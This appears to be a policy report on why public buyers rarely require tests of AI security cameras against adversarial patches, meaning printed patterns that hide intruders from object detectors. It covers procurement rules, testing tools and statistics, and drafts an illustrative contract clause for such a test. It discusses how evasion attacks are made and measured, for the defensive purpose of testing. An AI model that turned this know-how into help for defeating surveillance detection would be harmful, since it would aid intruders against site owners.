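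Most security cameras are not high-risk under the AI Act, so their buyers would more likely use the light version of the clauses described in the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*. Buyers can customise this version, but Sanchez-Graells points out that the 2023 edition had no default provisions for conformity assessment or audits. A buyer starting from that edition would have had to add both an attack test and the right to check it.

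British police forces and councils have less specific guidance. In England and Wales, they must take account of the government's surveillance camera code, under which operators should consider approved technical standards relevant to their systems. The code could therefore introduce an attack test only if one of those standards included it.

Some of the newest US purchasing rules concentrate on language models. Early in 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, drafted a clause to cover all "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" (GSA, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). A rule proposed that summer would narrow the clause to cases where a large language model will process government data (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). The clause would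 no longer cover an ordinary object detector.

### Defence rules that require evasion tests

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) comes closest to mandating attack tests. For military systems that use AI, it governs operational tests, which check whether a system works in realistic use, and live-fire tests, which check, among other things, whether it can survive enemy action. The live-fire tests "must" include evasion, which the manual defines as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system. This definition covers a patch that hides a vehicle from a drone's detector.

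The manual focuses on supervised learning, the usual way to train an object detector, and excludes generative AI. Testers must withhold a set of test data from the developers and consider how compressing a model to run on different hardware affects it. Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. The manual sets no maximum rate of successful evasion, so the test results alone do not determine the decision about a system.

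Other documents on military testing describe similar tasks. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists adversarial testing among the methods to use during development. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from an independent advisory body, describes the US Air Force's test process as responsible for finding both attacks and environmental conditions that degrade performance. Unlike civilian purchasing rules, these documents treat an opponent as part of the normal operating environment.

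U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence law, now requires the department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover "adversarial tampering with artificial intelligence systems". A contractor could argue that a printed patch doesn't qualify, because it changes the scene rather than the system. The department must also weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development. A companion provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the department 180 days to develop a security policy for its AI systems.

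The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), one of the schemes that Congress wants the framework to build on, is under review. It checks how well defence contractors protect information. In August 2026 the department suspended the scheme's second phase, which was due to begin on 10 November, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). Self-assessments under the first phase continue.

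The defence department requires evasion tests even though, like civilian buyers, it lacks an agreed pass mark, has few experienced testers and buys models that change. Unlike most civilian buyers, it expects to face an enemy, has its own test organisations and can bargain for access to a supplier's model. These differences may help explain why civilian buyers do not require attack tests.

### Pass marks, model access and testers

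The lack of an agreed acceptance criterion is the best-documented obstacle. The published standards contain no limit that a buyer could copy, and the EU's annexes leave buyers to write their own. This explains why tenders would lack a pass mark, but not why a buyer wouldn't ask for a test and a report, which the defence manual requires even though it sets no pass mark.

Public buyers have also put vaguer requirements into contracts when their leaders insisted. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes contract terms for language models based on two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Neither has an obvious pass mark. The Defense Department instead asks for documentation and gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about outputs that may break the rules. An executive order made these principles mandatory,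 but nobody with similar authority has made attack tests mandatory for civilian cameras.

Military testers provide good evidence that access to the model is hard to get. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many methods for testing AI are inadequate for defence purchases because the developers and the government's testers work for separate organisations. Department of Defense testers are therefore supposed to help write contracts that give them the model's architecture, trained parameters and training data. A town council that buys forty cameras has much less bargaining power, and its installer may not have the model to hand over. OMB requires vendors to give federal agencies the access they need for an independent evaluation, but does not specify that this includes the model's parameters.

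Lack of access to a model's internals rules out a white-box test, but it doesn't explain why a buyer would skip a simpler one. Anyone who owns a camera can walk past it with a printed adversarial pattern. A pass would prove little, since patches designed for one model often work poorly on another, but a failure would be worth knowing about.

Qualified testers also appear to be scarce. In March 2025 the US military's research agency, DARPA (2025), told potential contractors that "Operational AI red-teaming does not exist". Red-teaming means having testers play the attacker. The agency was presenting a new programme to fill this gap, so it had a reason to stress the problem. But the defence manual had made evasion tests compulsory only three months earlier, and if DARPA was right, the department had required a test it had no established way to carry out. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme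 for DARPA, likewise sees no well-developed capability or wider ecosystem for assessing AI systems already on the battlefield.

European assessors had a similar problem, at least in 2023. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency, found no standards for the skills and tools of the people who would assess AI systems. Conventional cybersecurity is better organised. *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (Department of War, 2026) requires independent teams, qualified under existing directives, to run cyber tests on all the US defence department's systems. A buyer can therefore ask for a recognised qualification when it wants a network tested, but for a patch test it has to judge for itself whether the tester made a strong patch.

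The shortage could be a result of weak demand as well as a cause of it. Laboratories sell attack tests for face recognition, where a certificate helps a supplier win customers. More of them might test object detectors if large buyers asked for it, though that is conjecture.

### Cost, updates and secrecy

There is little public evidence of what an attack test on a security camera costs. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* describes a $3.9 million contract under DARPA's programme. But the contract covers autonomous ground and air systems and includes cyberattacks and electronic warfare, so it can't be used to estimate the price of testing one camera.

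The cost of a test matters most when a single buyer has to pay it. If a test cost €30,000, it would add 50% to the price of a €60,000 installation, but only €6 per installation if spread across 5,000 installations of the same product. Under the EU model clauses, a buyer who orders an audit pays any outside auditor and normally compensates the supplier for its time, unless the audit finds a breach. The buyer may also publish the conclusions, which would help other customers who paid nothing. Each buyer therefore has a reason to wait for another to order the test.

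This incentive argument fits small buyers best. A central purchasing body, an insurer or a group of airports could split the cost of a test. Cost is therefore a weak explanation for why national purchasing rules do not require attack tests, unless officials think even a shared test would be poor value.

Updates make attack tests more expensive because someone has to repeat them, but the same is true of ordinary performance tests, which public buyers still ask for. OMB requires contracts to allow regular monitoring, perhaps every three or six months. It also encourages agencies to require that each new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor return to the old version if the new one falls short. An agency could apply the same rule to a limit on how often attacks succeed.

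The EU clauses handle updates less well. The supplier must repeat its conformity assessment after a "Substantial Modification", which the European Commission defines partly as an unplanned change that affects compliance. Retraining may make a detector easier to fool without changing its ordinary accuracy, so the supplier would need to repeat the attack test to find out whether the update requires a new assessment. Buyers can partly solve this problem by ordering an audit once a year, which they can do without showing that anything has changed.

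Fear of revealing weaknesses may also discourage attack tests. A report on a pattern that defeats an airport's cameras would help an intruder, and a public body might have to release it under freedom-of-information law. A supplier could lose sales over a bad result even if its competitors' products were worse. OMB forbids contract terms that would stop agencies from sharing a vendor's test results internally, which suggests that officials see secrecy as a practical problem. But that rule covers tests of every kind and doesn't show that anyone refused an attack test to keep a weakness secret, so this explanation is conjecture for now. The fear also shouldn't be much of an obstacle, since a laboratory can report the failure rate and keep the pattern confidential.

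### Who pays for a missed intruder

Suppliers seldom have to pay when someone evades their detector. The indemnities in the EU model clauses cover claims over intellectual property, data protection and similar rights, but not the loss from a burglary the system failed to detect. According to Sanchez-Graells, the Commission left terms on acceptance and liability to the main contract when it published the clauses in 2023. A buyer can add those terms there, but alarm companies often limit their liability to a small sum.

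Even without such a limit, the buyer would find it hard to prove that the pattern caused the missed detection, rather than darkness or a badly placed camera, and that an alarm would have prevented the loss. A supplier therefore has little financial reason to test its product against attacks.

A warehouse owner who cannot recover a loss from the supplier has more reason to check the system before paying for it. Weak liability can explain why suppliers do not volunteer attack tests, but it explains buyers' failure to request them only if buyers are unaware of the risk, think it is small or expect their insurers to pay.

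Many buyers may not reward suppliers for testing of any kind. In the IPVM discussion, one participant distinguished tests that help sell a product from tests that find out whether it works. This participant considered Britain's i-LIDS scheme the best of very few options for helping to sell a product, but thought that even i-LIDS did little for marketing. This is one undated opinion from a trade forum, but if customers paid little attention to a certificate for detecting people in rain and fog, suppliers had little reason to expect that a certificate for resisting adversarial patches would win them business.

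### The thin record of real attacks

A buyer who looks for evidence of real patch attacks will find little from the US military. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* says that researchers have confirmed the risk from patches, usually in simulations or well-controlled physical tests, but that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The statement concerns battlefield systems, and an armed force that had used or suffered such an attack might keep it secret. DARPA concludes that the risks remain largely unknown, not that they are small.

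There are few recorded attacks on deployed systems, perhaps because such attacks are rare. Intruders have easier methods, printed patches often fail at a distance, and a burglar who prepares for one detector may encounter a different one. If so, buyers are right to spend their money on lighting and secure passwords rather than on attack tests.

It is also possible that some attacks succeed and nobody notices. The EU model clauses require a system to log events that help identify risks, but an undetected intruder creates no event to log. If the owner later discovers a theft, the police will watch the footage to identify the thief, and may never ask why the software raised no alarm.

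How much an empty record tells us depends on how often someone would recognise and report an attack. The table shows how many attacks would have to take place before the chance of no reports at all fell below 5%, if each had the same independent chance of being reported:

| Chance that someone reports an attack | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |

Nobody knows what share of attacks on security cameras is discovered, but it is probably low, because someone has to suspect the detector and then examine it to recognise an attack. If one in a hundred were discovered, more than 200 attacks could easily have happened without being reported. An empty record would be good evidence that almost none had happened if the share were much higher, such as half.

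The chance of noticing an attack also depends on the kind of attack. A pattern that makes a system report people who are not there fills the log with false alarms, and the guards will complain. A lack of such complaints is therefore fairly good evidence that no one has tried to wear the guards out, but much weaker evidence that no one has tried to hide an intruder.

Attacks are most likely to have left evidence in footage of known break-ins, so site owners could improve the record by running that footage through a second detector of a different design. Because patches often transfer poorly, the second detector would sometimes find a person whom a patch had hidden from the first. Someone could then check the scenes where the detectors disagree for unusual patterns. Most of the disagreements would probably be ordinary mistakes, and the check would miss any break-in that nobody had discovered.

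The first reading is more plausible for ordinary warehouses, because attackers have simpler methods and physical attacks are unreliable. It is less convincing for border crossings or military sites, where an opponent can prepare for months and has good reason to keep a working method secret.

Governments sometimes act before there is a record of attacks. The Section 889 clause covers any maker that the US defence secretary reasonably believes to be connected to the Chinese government, even if no one has shown that its cameras caused harm. The defence manual requires evasion tests even though no one has publicly demonstrated such an attack in combat. In both cases, officials had a particular kind of opponent in mind. Buyers of ordinary warehouse cameras usually do not, and this is probably a bigger reason they seldom ask for attack tests than the technical obstacles, which did not stop the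 military from requiring a test.

### Attack tests that buyers can commission

DARPA's SABER programme is the clearest case of a public body paying for attack tests. The agency wants to build a model red team with the techniques, tools and skills to assess military AI. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, the work will use physical adversarial attacks, among other methods, on systems that the military expects to deploy within one to three years, so there should be time to fix some of the weaknesses it finds. But DARPA is paying to develop a test capability, and a camera buyer would need something much cheaper and more routine.

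A commercial testing service for the security industry already exists. *Advai*, a case study in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, describes how the company Advai tests object detectors. The company changes the lighting, rotates images and adds camera noise to look for natural weaknesses. It also makes small adversarial changes to trusted images to look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The tests can take place before and after a system enters service.

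Advai wrote the case study itself, in collaboration with the British government's collection of AI assurance techniques. The case study names no client and reports no results, so it shows that the service is available but not that a camera buyer has made it a condition of purchase. The company acknowledges that its tests cannot cover every attack, that greater resistance may reduce accuracy, and that the client needs a new assessment whenever the model changes or new data comes in.

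Advai describes adversarial changes as a reliable way to assess robustness to natural conditions as well, which would let a buyer cover two risks with one test. Research on image classifiers is divided on this, so a buyer would still need separate results for fog and darkness. According to the case study, the adversarial part of the service alters stored images, so a buyer worried about someone in a patterned jacket would also have to ask for a test in front of the camera.

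## How an attack test could be written into a contract

If a contract states only that a system "shall resist adversarial patches", the buyer and supplier are left to argue about the meaning after a failure. The more precise clause below is an illustration, not an existing requirement. It covers an imaginary electricity substation where cameras on 4 m poles must raise an alarm when a person enters the strip inside the fence. A fence sensor provides a second layer of protection.

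1. Threat model. The intruder wants to cross the strip without an alarm. The intruder owns a camera of the same model, has obtained the detector inside it and has a month to prepare a printed pattern, but cannot reach the site's network.
2. Model version and camera. The supplier identifies the detector by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. It also lists the software version, image size, confidence threshold, alarm rule, camera model and firmware.
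3. Operating conditions. The tester uses the installed cameras, by day and under the site's infrared lamps at night, on the two routes that are hardest to watch. At least 30 people share the walks equally, in random order.
4. Attack set. The tester chooses four attacks, none larger than 40 × 50 cm. At least two are patches made for this detector by dissimilar methods, and at least one is designed to defeat any patch defence in the product. The supplier knows the size limit but does not see the patterns before the test.
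5. Access. The supplier gives the tester the model file and the software needed to run it, under a confidentiality agreement.
6. Measure. Each walk is one trial. It counts as a detection if an intrusion alarm for the right zone reaches the guard within three seconds of the walker entering the strip.
7. Acceptance criterion. The tester makes ten walks with each combination of attack, route and lighting, then 300 new walks with the combination that the system detected least often. The lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for those 300 walks must be at least 85%. At the same settings, the system must also meet the contract's limits on ordinary missed intrusions and false alarms. A supplier that fails may correct the system and pay for one full repeat with new patterns.
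8. Updates. Any change to the items listed under 2 suspends the result. Before an update goes live, the tester repeats the attacks digitally with newly made patterns. If the attack success rate has risen by more than five percentage points, the tester also repeats the walks. The walks take place again every two years in any case.
9. Sensitive results. The buyer and the supplier receive the rates and the conditions. The tester keeps the patterns and the attack footage encrypted and releases only what the supplier needs to correct a fault. The buyer may share the rates with other public buyers.

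This wording could go in the robustness annex that the EU model clauses leave blank, and item 3 could use the names for difficult conditions from IEC 62676-6. The indicators in IEEE 3129 might work for the digital tests in item 8, if they suit an object detector. The threat model excludes tampering with video on the network, so the contract would need separate security terms for it.

### A precedent in nuclear security

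Much of this procedure already exists for other kinds of perimeter alarm. *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), a draft guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, advises sites to find the most vulnerable spot on each stretch of the perimeter and the way of crossing most likely to succeed there, such as crawling or jumping. The site then concentrates its tests on that spot. It tests the stretches in random order, so that none is always tested at the same time of day, and tests again after any repair.

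The guide covers sensors such as microwave beams and taut wires, but not video analytics. NRC would consider a new type of sensor only after both the site and a qualified independent body, such as a national laboratory, had tested it. For vibration sensors on fences, NRC also recommends tests of fence-cutting and "other means of defeating detection unique to these systems". An adversarial patch is a means of defeating detection unique to machine vision, so a patch test would apply the same principle to cameras.

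The draft is not in force. In September 2026, NRC's *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, an official list of guides, still showed the 1997 edition as the latest. Even a final guide would only describe an acceptable method, and a site could use a different one.

### What 300 walks can establish

Suppose the system detects people in 270 of the 300 attacked walks, or 90%. Another 300 walks would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which true detection rates are reasonably consistent with a count. If p is the observed rate, n the number of walks and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its lower end is

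(p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here the lower end of the range is (0.9 + 0.0064 − 0.0345) ÷ 1.0128, or about 86%, and the upper end is about 93%. The result therefore supports a requirement of 85% but not 90%. To support 90%, the system would have to detect at least 281 of the 300 walks.

Smaller tests leave more doubt:

| Walks | 95% interval if the system detects 90% of them | Detections needed to support 85% |
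|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% to 97% | 30 |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 92 |
| 300 | 86% to 93% | 268 |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 873 |

A supplier also needs some margin. A system with a true detection rate of 90% would reach 268 detections only about 70% of the time, while one with a true rate of 92% would do so about 96% of the time. The buyer chooses the 85% requirement based on what else protects the site. If a fence sensor independently catches 90% of intruders and the vision system detects 85% of patch wearers, 1.5% of patch wearers would get past both.

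NRC's draft has a design goal of 90% detection with 95% confidence, which a site can demonstrate with 30 detections in 30 crossings. A sensor with a true detection rate of exactly 90% would pass that test only about 4% of the time. Using the lower end of a Wilson interval is stricter and would give such a sensor roughly a 2.5% chance of passing. But if the site misses one crossing and finds no fault, it may add ten more and pass with 39 out of 40, or continue to 50 and pass with 48. These extra chances raise the same sensor's pass rate to about 14%. The illustrative clause avoids this by fixing the number of walks in advance and allowing only one repeat.

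### Why the tester counts walks

Counting video frames instead of walks would make a small test look much more precise than it is, because the frames from one walk mostly repeat the same person, pattern and light. At 30 frames a second, ten walks of ten seconds each produce 3,000 frames. If the system detects the walker in every frame of nine walks and in no frame of the tenth, it has detected a person in 2,700 of 3,000 frames, and the formula gives an interval of 89% to 91%. But the test contains only ten walks, and the interval for nine detections out of ten is 60% to 98%.

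Walks can be too alike as well. If ten people each make 30 walks, one person's height or way of moving may affect all 30. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of walks per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so 300 walks are worth about 77 independent ones. The lower end of the interval then falls from 86% to 81%, and 270 detections no longer support 85%. With 30 people making ten walks each, it is 84%, still slightly too low. The tester should therefore check whether results differ between walkers and widen the interval if they do. Different prints of the pattern and different nights can cause the same problem.

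### Why the figure covers only the attacks tried

The interval accounts for chance variation across the 300 walks, but not for the choice of attacks. An untried attack might hide the walker four times in five, and even 10,000 walks with other patterns would not reveal it. A pass therefore means that the system met the limit against the most effective combination the tester found.

The clause requires all 300 final walks to test one combination, because averaging results across attacks would hide the worst attack, as it would for fakes in face recognition.

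The ten preliminary walks per combination are only a rough way to choose the combination for the final walks. If the system's true detection rate is 70% for one combination and 90% for another, ten walks with each would show fewer detections for the first about four times in five. The final walks have to be new because a combination may come last in the preliminary round partly by bad luck, and including those walks would make the system look worse than it is.

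### Three levels of effort

With four attacks, two routes and two lighting conditions, the preliminary round takes 160 walks and the final one 300. Another 40 in ordinary clothes and with a plain panel, for comparison, make 500. At five minutes each, that is about 42 hours, or roughly one working week, plus the time needed to make the patterns. A buyer could start with something cheaper:

| Evidence | Effort | What it can show | What it cannot show |
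|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own results | A few hours of reading | Which model, attacks and conditions the supplier says it tested | Whether a stronger attack would have worked, or whether the results hold at the site |
| Black-box test by the buyer | One or two days at the site | Whether existing patterns, or patterns made on other models, defeat the installed system | Whether a pattern made for its detector would |
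| Independent white-box test | About a week of walks, plus preparation | How often the system detects people under strong attacks made for it | Whether it resists attacks nobody tried, or how likely an intruder is to obtain the model |

A short black-box test is enough to reveal a serious weakness. If a pattern hid people in 30% of walks, a test of 30 walks would have about a 1 in 44,000 chance of missing it. If the pattern worked in only 10% of walks, the chance would be about 1 in 25.

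A buyer who cannot get the model should ask the tester to make the attack patterns using the public detectors the model was most likely built from. The test report should still call this a black-box test, since the guess about the model's origin may be wrong.

White-box results can also exaggerate the danger, since most demonstrations took place in laboratories where, as DARPA points out, researchers controlled the data and had access to the model's internals. The illustrative clause partly addresses this by having the tester make the patterns with the model but measure their effect with the installed cameras. The test still represents an intruder who has the model, which is a reasonable precaution at a substation but probably excessive for a shop.

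The buyer can use all three levels in the same purchase. It could ask every bidder for its own test results, run the black-box test on two or three finalists, and pay for a white-box test of the preferred system only. It should keep the runner-up's offer open until the preferred system passes, because otherwise it will be under pressure to accept a system that failed.

### Public tools for the digital tests

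For items 4 and 8, a tester could use NIST's *Dioptra*, a free platform for running and recording tests of AI models, instead of writing all the software. Its intended uses include auditing models and assessing them during acquisition. It saves a snapshot of each experiment so that others can repeat it, which would help a tester compare an updated detector with the old one. NIST's *Motivation*, a page on the platform's purpose, lists printed patches among the attacks testers might study.

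Dioptra appears to be under active development. According to PyPI (2026), the main index of Python software, NIST released version 1.0.0 in January 2026 and version 1.1.0 in February. Version 1.1.0 can check who a user is but still cannot limit what each user sees. A laboratory that tests several suppliers' products would therefore need separate installations or other safeguards to comply with item 9.

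The other main tools come from Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a US military research programme on defences against adversarial examples. DARPA's *GARD* lists the programme's public products, which include Armory, a testbed for repeatable evaluations of defences; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), for evaluating and defending models; and the APRICOT dataset, for research on physical patches aimed at object detectors. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office and planned to end the programme in fiscal 2024.

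The public versions have received less attention since then:

| Tool | Latest known release or change |
|---|---|
| Dioptra | Version 1.1.0, February 2026 |
| ART | Version 1.20.1, July 2025 |
| Armory-library, successor to Armory | Release in June 2024, code change in July 2025 |
| Original Armory | Code change in January 2024 |

Development of the original Armory has ended, according to its successor's page, Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library*. The dates for the two Armory versions come from the software indexes DepScope (*armory-library*) and Ecosyste.ms (*armory-library* and *armory-testbed*). The two Ecosyste.ms records date from September 2025, so they would not show later work. A laboratory starting now would have more reason to choose Dioptra, and could probably add ART's attacks to it, since Dioptra accepts existing Python packages.

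ART's latest release is version 1.20.1, according to *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* on the download tracker pepy.tech. *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* on releasealert.dev describes a critical security flaw in that version. One component loads model files in a way that could let a malicious file run code on the tester's computer. White-box testers load other companies' model files, so the work should be done on an isolated machine.

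US defence testers have their own selection of ART's methods, called HEART. *Introduction to HEART*, from JATIC, the Pentagon's programme for AI test tools, describes a package that covers black-box, white-box and physically realisable attacks and has an interface for people who do little programming. A civilian laboratory could use the same categories to plan its attack set.

Public test programmes are less directly useful so far. NIST's *AITE*, which began in July 2026, tests volunteers' models on data their developers have not seen, a precaution that an attack test needs too. Its first tasks use vision-language models for quantum science, genomics and public safety. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes a testbed for AI that supports energy operations, planning and grid management. The substation's operator would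 still have to commission the walks itself, because software that tests a model on image files cannot show whether an alarm reaches the guard.
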